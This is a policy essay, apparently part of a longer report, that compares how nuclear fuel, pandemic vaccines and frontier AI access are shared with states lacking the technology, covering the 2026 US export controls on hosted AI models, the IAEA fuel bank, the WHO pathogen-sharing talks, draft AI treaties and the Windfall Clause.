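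The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the department let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, putting domestic users first, as had happened with vaccine in 2009. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

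The department used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice that a particular company now needs a licence. The department can send one without issuing a public rule or giving warning. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to review it, according to S&P Global (2026).

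The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Hosted access to an AI model appears to fit that description.

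The government's best counter-argument is that hosted access might count as releasing the technology itself, because a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

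Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the government and changing its safeguards. Even a legally weak order can therefore stop delivery for as long as a shortage or an emergency lasts.

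Other developers now have reason to ask the government first. On the day the Commerce Department partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such requests are voluntary in name only. It adds that the administration finalized a framework for new models in August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As long as the answer is unknown outside the administration, a company cannot be sure it will be allowed to give another state the access it promised.

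*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that even allied users can lose access to a frontier model overnight. It cites Microsoft's 2025 attempt to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise commits Microsoft only to try to prevent a suspension. This is still useful, because a company that must contest an order cannot use it as an excuse to stop delivery. But customers could still be without the service while the case continued.

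### National-security exceptions

Trade agreements usually let a government restrict exports for security reasons. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main WTO treaty on goods, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This exception covers only certain cases, including action relating to fissionable materials, such as reactor fuel, and action taken during a war or other emergency in international relations. The WTO's agreement on services, which would probably govern hosted access to AI, has a similar exception.

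Governments disagree about who judges whether the exception applies. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a WTO panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the government was acting in good faith. The United States maintains that each state decides for itself. In 2022, panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings have had no legal effect.

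A benefit-sharing agreement could narrow the exception, for example by requiring written reasons or setting a time limit. Governments would probably resist this most for the technologies they consider most dangerous.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The nuclear field has tried to solve the problem by delivering some of the fuel in advance. The IAEA's fuel bank is a stock of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power reactors, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA already owns and controls the uranium, so no supplier has to grant a new export licence to get it into the bank in a crisis. The stock is 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one typical large reactor, and the agency estimates that it could power a large city for three years.

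A country can buy from the bank only as a last resort. According to the IAEA's rules for the bank, all of these conditions must hold:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get uranium on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in the country.
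- The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with inspections there.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to inspection.

The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed, so a supplier state has no veto over an individual sale. But Board members could obstruct a sale by raising a problem with the buyer's inspections, since an issue under consideration is enough to disqualify the buyer. The buyer must also pay the full cost of replacing the uranium, so the bank protects it from a refusal to sell but not from high prices.

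India could not have used the bank in 1980, because it refused comprehensive inspections. If a state has accepted the non-proliferation rules, the bank protects it from unrelated quarrels with a supplier. The bank does not protect states that reject those rules or are in dispute with inspectors, which are the states most likely to lose their supplies.

Setting up the bank took nine years. The Board approved it in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* lists three documents in the bank's legal framework: an agreement with the host state, a technical agreement, and a contract with the plant. The host-state agreement, published as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/916*, was necessary because the uranium is stored in Kazakhstan, which could otherwise stop it from leaving. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official,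 argued that the uranium should also not require consent from the states that supplied it. Otherwise one of those states could block a later sale, much as the United States had blocked fuel for Tarapur.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the uranium also needs a transit route through another country. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015 and made another with China, along with separate contracts with transport companies. Both countries sell reactor fuel themselves, but having two routes makes it harder for either to stop a delivery alone. A buyer would still need a factory in some country to turn the uranium into fuel for its particular reactor.

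Donors funded the bank with $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The uranium arrived in two shipments in October and December 2019. No country has requested any since then, according to the plant's operator in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This may only be because the commercial market works well, but it also means that nobody has tested the transit agreements in a real crisis.

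The IAEA has also approved a British-led scheme in which the government promises not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. This costs much less than buying and storing uranium, and can cover far more of it. But a later parliament could change the law, as Congress did in 1978.

### What a holder can deliver in advance

Delivering benefits in advance removes the holder's chance to refuse when refusal is most tempting. However, it is expensive because someone must pay for goods that may never be needed, and it works only for benefits that keep their value in storage.

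| Benefit | Can a non-holder store it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | It may buy nothing during a shortage |
| Reactor fuel | Yes, for decades | A stock covers few reactors, and fuel assemblies fit only certain designs |
| Antivirals and syringes | Yes, for years | They expire and need replacing |
| Vaccine for a new virus | Only in part | Nobody knows the strain in advance |
| Know-how | Yes, once people have learned it | Holders resist sharing it, and skills need practice |
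| Hosted access to AI | No | The holder can switch it off |
| AI model weights | Yes | The holder cannot take them back, and newer models overtake them |

Vaccine stored in advance may not match the next pandemic virus. In 2007 GSK promised WHO 50 million doses of H5N1 vaccine for a stockpile, but the next pandemic, two years later, was H1N1. A percentage of real-time production avoids this mismatch because the company makes the vaccine after the virus has appeared, but that timing also exposes the vaccine to export bans. WHO could reduce the risk by storing syringes and antivirals in advance and relying on vaccine makers in several countries, so that no single government could stop most of its supply. COVAX lacked this protection because it depended on Serum.

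Hosted access is harder to protect. An AI company could sell a country a year of use in advance, but the country would own only a claim to future service. Moving the computers abroad might not help, because the June 2026 order also covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A copy of the weights held by a neutral body would be more like the fuel bank. But 90 tonnes of uranium can supply only about one reactor, whereas anyone who obtained the weights could copy them without limit. A government worried enough to restrict hosted access would be unlikely to license such a copy.

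## What the states without the technology can withhold

A government that blocks a delivery risks little if the other side has nothing it needs. Sceptics therefore expect holders to share benefits only while non-holders can still withhold something, such as consent to a treaty or samples of a virus. Defenders of a general treaty promise expect holders to keep cooperating after that leverage is gone. The NPT is a test case because its non-holders gave up much of their leverage in May 1995.

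### The indefinite extension of the NPT

Italy and several other states opposed making the NPT permanent, so Article X required the parties to meet after 25 years. A majority would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The nuclear-weapon states and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and a group of mostly non-aligned states proposed renewable 25-year periods, after each of which a majority could end the treaty, starting in 2020. But more than 100 of the roughly 178 parties co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, so it already had a majority. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a divisive vote, and the parties adopted the extension without one, as part of a package.

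Non-holders received three things in the package. The parties agreed to hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. They adopted a set of principles that called for a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and talks on ending the production of bomb material. They also passed a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, supporting a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test-ban treaty was completed in 1996 but has never entered into force, the talks on bomb material have not begun, and the Middle East still has no such zone.

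The principles on peaceful uses called for preferential treatment of non-nuclear-weapon parties, more openness about export controls, and adequate resources for the IAEA's technical cooperation. They set no amounts, and several suppliers had already promised preferential treatment in 1975. Non-holders thus used most of their leverage on disarmament and the Middle East, and Article IV remained about as vague as before.

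Critics argue that non-holders gave up their periodic chance to refuse renewal in exchange for promises that the nuclear powers could then neglect. Arab states make this complaint most often, since they regard the Middle East resolution as part of the bargain for the extension. The complaint is reasonable, but non-holders probably lost less leverage than it implies. Letting the treaty lapse would have freed every non-holder's neighbours to build a bomb, which is why so many non-holders supported the extension. The nuclear powers already had the votes for the extension, and the package gave them near-unanimity.

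Later events do not fit the sceptics' prediction very well. The IAEA's technical cooperation did not collapse after 1995, and donors launched the Peaceful Uses Initiative in 2010. However, the sums were modest, and non-holders could still refuse the stricter inspections that donors also wanted. Since 1995 non-holders' main threat at review conferences has been to block a final document, and the nuclear powers have shown that they can accept a conference ending without one.

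### How a published sequence replaces a sample

Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses in 2007 gave it leverage because vaccine makers needed the physical virus. Now they can often start from its genetic sequence, the order of the chemical letters in its genome. A company can download the sequence, order a synthetic copy of the gene for a protein on the virus's surface, and use it to make a vaccine that prompts the immune system to recognize that protein.

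Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January the American company Moderna and its government partners had settled the design of their vaccine without a sample of the virus. A company that works only from a published genome has received no material, so a contract like the SMTA2 does not apply to it.

Physical samples still have uses. Most flu vaccine makers grow the virus in eggs or cells, and developers of any vaccine want to check that it protects against the live virus. But once an outbreak has spread, a company may be able to get samples from patients in its own country. The country where the outbreak started therefore has the most leverage in the first weeks, when withholding samples also does the most harm.

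### The promise of 20%

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It covers pathogens with pandemic potential in general and is meant to cover sequences as well as samples. Under Article 12, each "participating manufacturer" must sign a binding contract with WHO, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025). In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer must give WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease.

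The company must donate at least 10% of its production. It reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, "with flexibility" according to the company's nature and capacity. If a manufacturer makes 10 million doses a week, WHO can count on one million free doses, while the second million is a target. This still improves on most of the influenza contracts, in which the donated and reserved shares total 10%.

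Developing states had wanted the duty to start earlier, in a public health emergency of international concern, which is a lower level of alert than a pandemic emergency. *No Firm Commitments for Early Access or Production Rights in Pandemic Deal* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2025), an account for the campaign group Third World Network, reports that the Africa Group asked for 20% of production as a donation at this level. At one point African negotiators offered to accept 15%, and later any minimum that WHO negotiated in advance. The final text has no percentage for this level and promises only "options". It treats licences for manufacturers in developing countries the same way, although the Africa Group had asked for a firm commitment to royalty-free licences.

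This gap would matter in an outbreak like the mpox epidemic in Africa. WHO declared that epidemic an international emergency in August 2024, but the 20% promise would probably not have applied to it. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan report that Africa needed 10 million doses of vaccine by the end of 2025, and that two manufacturers had pledged about 65,000 between them.

The Agreement also leaves "participating manufacturer" undefined. The parties are to settle the definition in the PABS Annex, along with the terms for sharing pathogens. In a draft from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU defined the term as a manufacturer that has "willingly entered into" a contract with WHO. Under that definition, the duty would bind only companies that chose to accept it.

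No state can sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the Annex, and 60 states must then ratify it before it enters into force. When it adopted the Agreement, the Assembly asked a working group to submit the Annex to its May 2026 meeting (WHO, 2025). On 1 May 2026 the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). The Assembly extended the talks to its 2027 meeting or an earlier special session, according to PAHO.

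### The deadlock over the Annex

The Africa Group treats access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits as inseparable. In July 2026 it proposed a "federated" system, which *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan 2026) describes. Sequences would stay in databases that countries or regions control. A manufacturer would register, accept the database's terms, and sign a WHO contract to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost. It could then analyse the data where they are stored and take away the results, but it could download the raw sequences only if the country that provided them agreed.

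This would restore some of the leverage Indonesia had, since a company would have to sign before it could work with the data. But if even one laboratory puts the sequence in an open database, anyone can copy it, and no country can withhold it again.

The EU assumes that scientists will keep sharing sequences in many places, and it proposed a "hybrid" system with three routes to a pathogen. *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a red route, on which a company signs a benefit-sharing contract before it gets access, an orange route, on which it promises to sign later, with no deadline, and a green route, on which it accepts no benefit-sharing conditions. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan oppose the EU's plan, but Cullinan confirms that it sets different requirements for different users. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public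 Health Convention told an interviewer that a hybrid model fits how scientists work and could bring in a wider range of benefits if it includes enforceable obligations.

More than 80 developing countries, with about three-quarters of the world's population, want standard contracts and registered users. They have also begun to withhold their own commitments. At the talks in September 2026, many developed countries wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a delegate from a developing country answered that his side could not accept a duty to share pathogens while developed countries objected to access contracts and early benefits.

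The drug industry accepts the set-aside in principle. In December 2025 its federation, IFPMA (2025), acknowledged the 20% target but wanted companies to be able to meet their obligations through donations, lower prices or voluntary licences, and warned that rigid duties would drive companies away. IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) also opposes mandatory payments and argues that the main bottlenecks have been financing, regulation and delivery, "not supply". The mpox epidemic partly supports this argument, because only about 543,000 of the 5.3 million doses pledged by governments and others had arrived by February 2025. The argument fits early 2021 poorly, when COVAX could not get the vaccine it had ordered.

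Meanwhile, the United States has been seeking pathogens outside WHO. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reports that the United States negotiated with several African governments for information on pathogens in exchange for aid against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Some of these governments could hardly refuse. Each deal gives American companies another possible source of pathogens and weakens the bargaining position of the states still holding out in Geneva.

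The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, one of the two chairs, said the talks had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new date for the Assembly to consider the Annex.

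### Attaching the duty to the sale of the product

Knowledge Ecology International, which earlier proposed a levy on pandemic products, thinks the negotiators are relying on the wrong source of leverage. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, the group's September 2026 briefing note (Love, 2026), argues that a company should need a WHO contract to sell a pandemic product, even if it has not used WHO's samples or data.

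Love argues that access to pathogens is weak leverage because companies will often have other sources, and gives three reasons. The COVID-19 virus spread so widely that samples were easy to get, sharing through WHO would not be exclusive, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens in other ways. A company with another source has little reason to promise WHO cheap or free doses.

He also thinks that conditions on access slow down research. Scientists learn more from a sequence when they can combine it with clinical records, protein structures, animal studies and wastewater data. If every user needs permission to share the sequence, and someone must track it through each new database, much of this pooling becomes impractical.

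His last reason is that artificial intelligence makes it hard to prove that a sequence was used. A model for designing drugs may be trained on millions of public sequences, and training blends information from them into shared numerical parameters. Later training on laboratory results changes those parameters again. When the model suggests a new vaccine, nobody can show which country's sequence it came from, so a duty that depends on such proof would be easy to dispute.

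Governments, by contrast, already decide which medicines companies may sell. Love's draft would require every party to the Agreement to ensure that any manufacturer seeking to register or sell a pandemic product in its territory has a binding contract with WHO that meets the 20% provision. The requirement would cover only the use of products against the pathogen in question, so a company could keep selling an old drug for its other uses without a contract. In lesser international emergencies, a second clause would give WHO options to obtain supplies on terms that suit the outbreak. WHO could still attach other conditions to its samples and data.

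Love concedes that governments and companies could ignore the requirement, as they could under any system, and that it would work only if enough countries applied it. He reports that the opposition comes from countries that do not want to enforce the allocations or do not believe others will.

### The case for keeping the link

Defenders of the link reply that open access elsewhere is a poor substitute for an agreed system. At the opening of the November talks, Pakistan argued that availability somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access", and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A government that expects no benefit may delay reporting an outbreak, and a rule about selling vaccines would not correct that.

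Shashikant and Ramakrishnan argue that tracing is difficult mainly because some databases let people download sequences anonymously. WHO would have to find thousands of users and persuade them to sign. If everyone registered first, WHO would at least know whom to ask. They point out that Germany has called GISAID open access even though it requires registration. Registration would identify a company that downloads a sequence itself, but it would not solve the problem Love raises of a model that someone else trained on old public data.

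*Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026) adds an objection of principle, that the Annex cannot bind states to share pathogens while leaving companies free to join or not. Love's proposal would meet this objection, since companies would have to sign. The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries that supports the link, complained in its *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) that the January draft did not oblige governments to make manufacturers sign WHO contracts or to enforce those contracts.

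The harder problem for developing states is that Love's rule would require them to trust the governments that control the large markets. Keeping the link lets them withhold pathogens themselves, however imperfectly, but if they give it up in exchange for the rule, they will have to rely on those governments after sharing their pathogens.

By most industry estimates, the United States accounts for nearly half of world spending on medicines and Europe for over a fifth, followed by China and Japan. The United States has left WHO and is unlikely to join the Agreement, so the EU is the market that matters most. It approves new vaccines for all 27 members in a single procedure, and few large manufacturers could afford to stay out. But the EU's own draft makes participation voluntary.

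Developing countries could apply the rule without the EU, but they would struggle to uphold it in a pandemic. Suppose Sudland refuses to register the only effective vaccine because its maker has no WHO contract. The maker can sell those doses to Norland the same week, and people in Sudland go without. Even the EU might waive the rule under such pressure. The threat would be more believable if companies had to sign during clinical trials, or before a government placed an advance order, when a refusal would not yet cause any deaths.

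### What non-holders of frontier AI could withhold

States without frontier AI have several things that its holders want. How much leverage each gives depends on whether the holders can get it elsewhere and whether the state can stop providing it later.

| What non-holders could withhold | Can holders replace it? | Is it used up once given? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of limits | No, if the state could build or host frontier AI | Yes if permanent, no if it needs renewal |
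| Markets | Small ones easily, the EU or India with difficulty | No |
| Minerals | Usually, within some years | No |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Easily before construction, slowly afterwards | No |
| Parts of the chip supply chain | Not for many years | Mostly no |
| Data | Partly | Yes, for each set of data |

**Acceptance of limits** was the non-holders' side of the bargain in the NPT. A state could similarly agree to let inspectors check its data centres, or not to train powerful models. Such a promise is valuable to a holder if the state has the money, engineers and chips to become a rival or to host one. Most states have none of these, so they would give up little by promising and get little in return. A fixed-term promise would at least keep its value in bargaining, because the state could refuse to renew it. The NPT's parties gave up that leverage in 1995, when they extended the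 treaty indefinitely.

**Markets** give a government leverage over a company for as long as the company wants to operate in them. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way for users to object to the use of their data. This pressure worked for a demand about the treatment of users, but it works less well for a demand for more access to AI, because a state that shuts out a model loses the access it already has. The threat is stronger if a rival supplier can replace the company.

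**Minerals** have brought some countries a share of an industry. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters there. A WTO panel ruled against the ban in 2022, but Indonesia's appeal left the ruling without effect. This approach would be harder to repeat with AI hardware. China dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chip and electronics makers need, but China itself holds the technology. Most other producers sell metals such as copper, which buyers can get from many countries.

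**Energy and sites** are unusual because the host's leverage can grow after the deal. Before construction, a company can choose among many countries with cheap power. Once it has built, it cannot move its buildings and power lines, and the host can raise taxes or threaten to cut off the electricity. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building a very large AI campus, may gain this leverage. But the United States can respond by refusing licences for new chips, and a data centre full of old chips soon loses its value.

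**The chip supply chain** contains the inputs that are hardest to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory inside them. Machines that ASML has already delivered keep working, but their owners need spare parts, servicing and eventually new models. The Dutch government has already refused to let ASML sell its best machines to China, largely at American urging. It would find it much harder to refuse sales to the United States, which supplies key components of the machines and helps defend the Netherlands.

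**Data**, like a virus sequence, cannot be taken back once copied. Developers have already copied much of the public web, and a country cannot remove its texts from a trained model. Love's point about proof also applies, since nobody can reliably show how much one country's data contributed to a model's abilities. New data, such as hospital records or recordings of less common languages, can still be worth withholding. The owner should settle the price before handing them over, because it will have little to bargain with afterwards.

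The states that most need a share of the benefits mostly lack the best leverage. The Netherlands, South Korea and the Emirates, which have more leverage, can negotiate for themselves and have little reason to use it to help poorer states. Poorer states could bargain as a group with their markets, minerals and acceptance of limits, but a holder can offer a few of them better terms to leave the group, as the United States has done with pathogens. Renewable commitments would help poorer states keep their leverage, but holders would offer less in return because a state that accepts limits for only five years could use that time to prepare to build its own models.

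## What treaty drafts and company charters on frontier AI now promise

Scholars and campaigners have drafted several treaties under which states would accept limits on AI. The drafts set out the limits in detail but offer states little in return. Some companies have made more specific promises, although OpenAI has already replaced its most generous one.

### Three treaty designs

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to develop. Under Article VII, each state would also "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally.

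The parties to Miotti's draft treaty would only have to work together on deciding what the measures should be. This is weaker than Article IV of the NPT, which at least covers an exchange of equipment, materials and information. The wording is closer to Article VI, on disarmament negotiations, which the Marshall Islands tried to enforce. If Sudland complained after ten years that it had received nothing, Norland could reply that it had attended every meeting and made proposals.

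Sudland could not take Norland to court without Norland's consent, because the draft leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides choose. Norland could also leave the treaty on six months' notice. A review conference would meet every year, which would give non-holders more chances to complain than the NPT does. The agency that the parties would negotiate to create would enforce the treaty, adjust the thresholds and study how to control powerful AI, but it would have no role in distributing benefits. Holders would have no duty to provide hosted access, but they would have to be able to cut it off, because the draft requires states to prepare to withdraw access to a dangerous model in an emergency.

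There might also be little to share, because the ban covers possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Parties to Miotti's treaty would have to give up that model and every model trained with more compute.

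A longer draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about artificial superintelligence. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put all large clusters of AI chips under an international agency's supervision. No article deals with benefit-sharing, though the preamble mentions "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI.

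The provision closest to a benefit is the rule on AI chip sales. The agency would have to authorize every sale, but would normally approve sales between parties to the treaty and refuse sales to outsiders. This would remove one obstacle for a buyer in Sudland without obliging any company in Norland to sell. The agency would not presume approval for sales of the machines that make the chips, and would first assess the risk that the buyer would divert them or leave the treaty.

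Under the draft, parties would get access to a model they had not trained only if its owner agreed. The draft bans large new training runs but lets existing models keep running, so companies that had trained frontier models before the treaty would keep them and nobody else could build an equivalent. The NPT similarly separates states that already had nuclear weapons from those that did not, but it at least promises the second group cooperation on peaceful uses.

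The funding rules also resemble those for nuclear energy. Members would have to pay assessed contributions to the agency's regular budget. Contributions for safety research and for capacity-building, including beneficial uses of safe AI, would be voluntary. The IAEA's technical cooperation already depends on voluntary contributions, and developing states have complained about that dependence for decades.

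The draft's limits, by contrast, would have strong enforcement. A party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council could then require it to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military strikes on data centres. A state that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A party could use the same procedure to complain that another party had misapplied the treaty, but the draft does not entitle it to any benefits.

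Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a similar agreement led by the United States and China. They suggest that "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure" could encourage other countries to join, with economic sanctions for those that need more persuasion. The benefits are therefore an inducement that the leading states may offer, and they do not specify how much access a country would get or for how long. Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars. They acknowledge that the agreement would forgo some beneficial AI, possibly for decades, a loss that non-holders would share.

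The third design makes access to chips the main reason to join. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement to support it. The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, for example by helping countries build skills and computing infrastructure. Participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed to meet the standards.

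Belfield expects access to chips to remain an inducement because chips become outdated within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile them and then ignore the rules. The supply chain is also so concentrated that a handful of governments could run the system. Both features give the holders more leverage than nuclear suppliers had in the 1970s, when there were more sellers and a reactor lasted for decades.

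But a country that met every standard would gain only permission to buy chips. If demand exceeded supply, a chipmaker could serve its largest American customers first without breaking the agreement. Belfield also discusses chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working. The certificates would help stop smuggling, but they would also make a delivered chip more like hosted access, because whoever issued them could switch it off. A recipient would need a rule on when the issuer may refuse renewal, and the proposal does not include one.

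Belfield concedes that critics could call the agreement an unfair division between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not, as they do with the NPT. He argues that it would still improve on existing export controls by offering excluded countries a way back in. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China. In that case, a country that failed the agency's standards might be able to turn to Chinese suppliers, which would weaken the agreement.

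| Question | Compute-cap treaty | Superintelligence treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | All parties | Nobody owes a benefit, but the agency should normally approve chip sales between parties | Nobody has to sell |
| What must they deliver? | Good-faith work on measures to spread benefits | Permission to trade in chips | Permission to buy advanced chips |
| What triggers it? | Entry into force | A proposed sale | A finding that the buyer meets the standards |
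| Who may claim? | Any party | Any party may complain about another | Not specified |
| What forum and remedy? | Negotiation | An executive council, whose remedies target dangerous AI | Not specified |
| How can a holder get out? | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and the loss of its large chip clusters | Not specified |
| Closest precedent | NPT Article VI | NPT inspections with voluntary IAEA aid | The Nuclear Suppliers Group |

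### Proposals that leave the duty open

Some American proposals would have the United States trade benefits for cooperation. It could offer money, protection or monitored use of its best models to states that regulate AI and keep dangerous systems from spreading. To protect its lead, it could share models one to three generations old, limit their speed, or keep the power to end access at any time. Each safeguard also makes the benefit less valuable to the recipient or easier to take back.

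Advocates of this approach recognize that other governments may not believe the offer. They suggest keeping smaller promises first to build a record, proceeding in steps that either side can reverse, ratifying the agreement as a treaty, or placing valuable assets with a neutral party that would release them to the victim of a breach. The last is the most useful for enforcement because, like the fuel bank, it puts something beyond the holder's control in advance. But if AI made one country so powerful that it no longer feared retaliation, that country could break its other promises with little consequence. Rewards for restraint could also lead a state to speed up its AI programme so that it had more to give up.

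Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use benefit-sharing to coerce weaker ones. A country whose hospitals and tax offices relied on an American AI model would find it hard to refuse a demand from Washington. They recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as digital infrastructure, and creating a forum where the intended recipients can help design more ambitious ones. They leave open which responsibilities each state and company should have.

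Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that in almost all cases resembling today's world, "something significant is owed to all". They give no amount, since it would depend on unmet needs, who contributed to the technology, and whether others were doing their share. They describe their claim as largely "mechanism agnostic", so free models, subsidized access, redistributed profits or even ordinary sales might satisfy the obligation. Both work at Google DeepMind, but they note that the paper does not necessarily reflect the company's views.

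Their argument does point to one promise that is already binding. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China is a party, but the United States signed the covenant without ratifying it. Parties need only take steps towards the right progressively and within their available resources, including through international cooperation. A separate protocol allows individuals to complain to a UN committee, but only about states that have accepted it, and neither China nor the United States has. A patient in Sudland therefore cannot use the covenant to demand access to a medical model from either country.

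### The 2026 summit and the United Nations

The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 put access for developing countries near the top of its agenda. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The accompanying Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources, is voluntary. Neither text obliges a state or company to deliver anything. Both resemble the parts of the PIP Framework under which governments "should urge" companies to share, and they lack the kind of contract that made the influenza promise binding.

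Belfield recounts that Anne Bouverot, who led the 2025 Paris summit, had earlier called for a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, along with a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest. The Paris declaration did not include this levy. The summit launched a foundation called Current AI with initial pledges of $400 million, so donors were willing to provide money but not to accept a formula setting their share.

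The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 includes commitments to help developing countries build AI capacity, but it is a political agreement, not a treaty. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can talk. Neither can order a holder to share benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI. The Assembly can recommend that members pay into such a fund but cannot make them do so.

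### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a contract under which an AI company promises to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The company would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning such profits, when the promise would cost it little. The donation would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output, so inflation and general economic growth would not trigger it.

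The paper's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket. A company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would pay as follows:

| Part of its profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Payment, as a share of world output |
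|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Next 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% |
| Last 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| **Total: 2%** | | **0.209%** |

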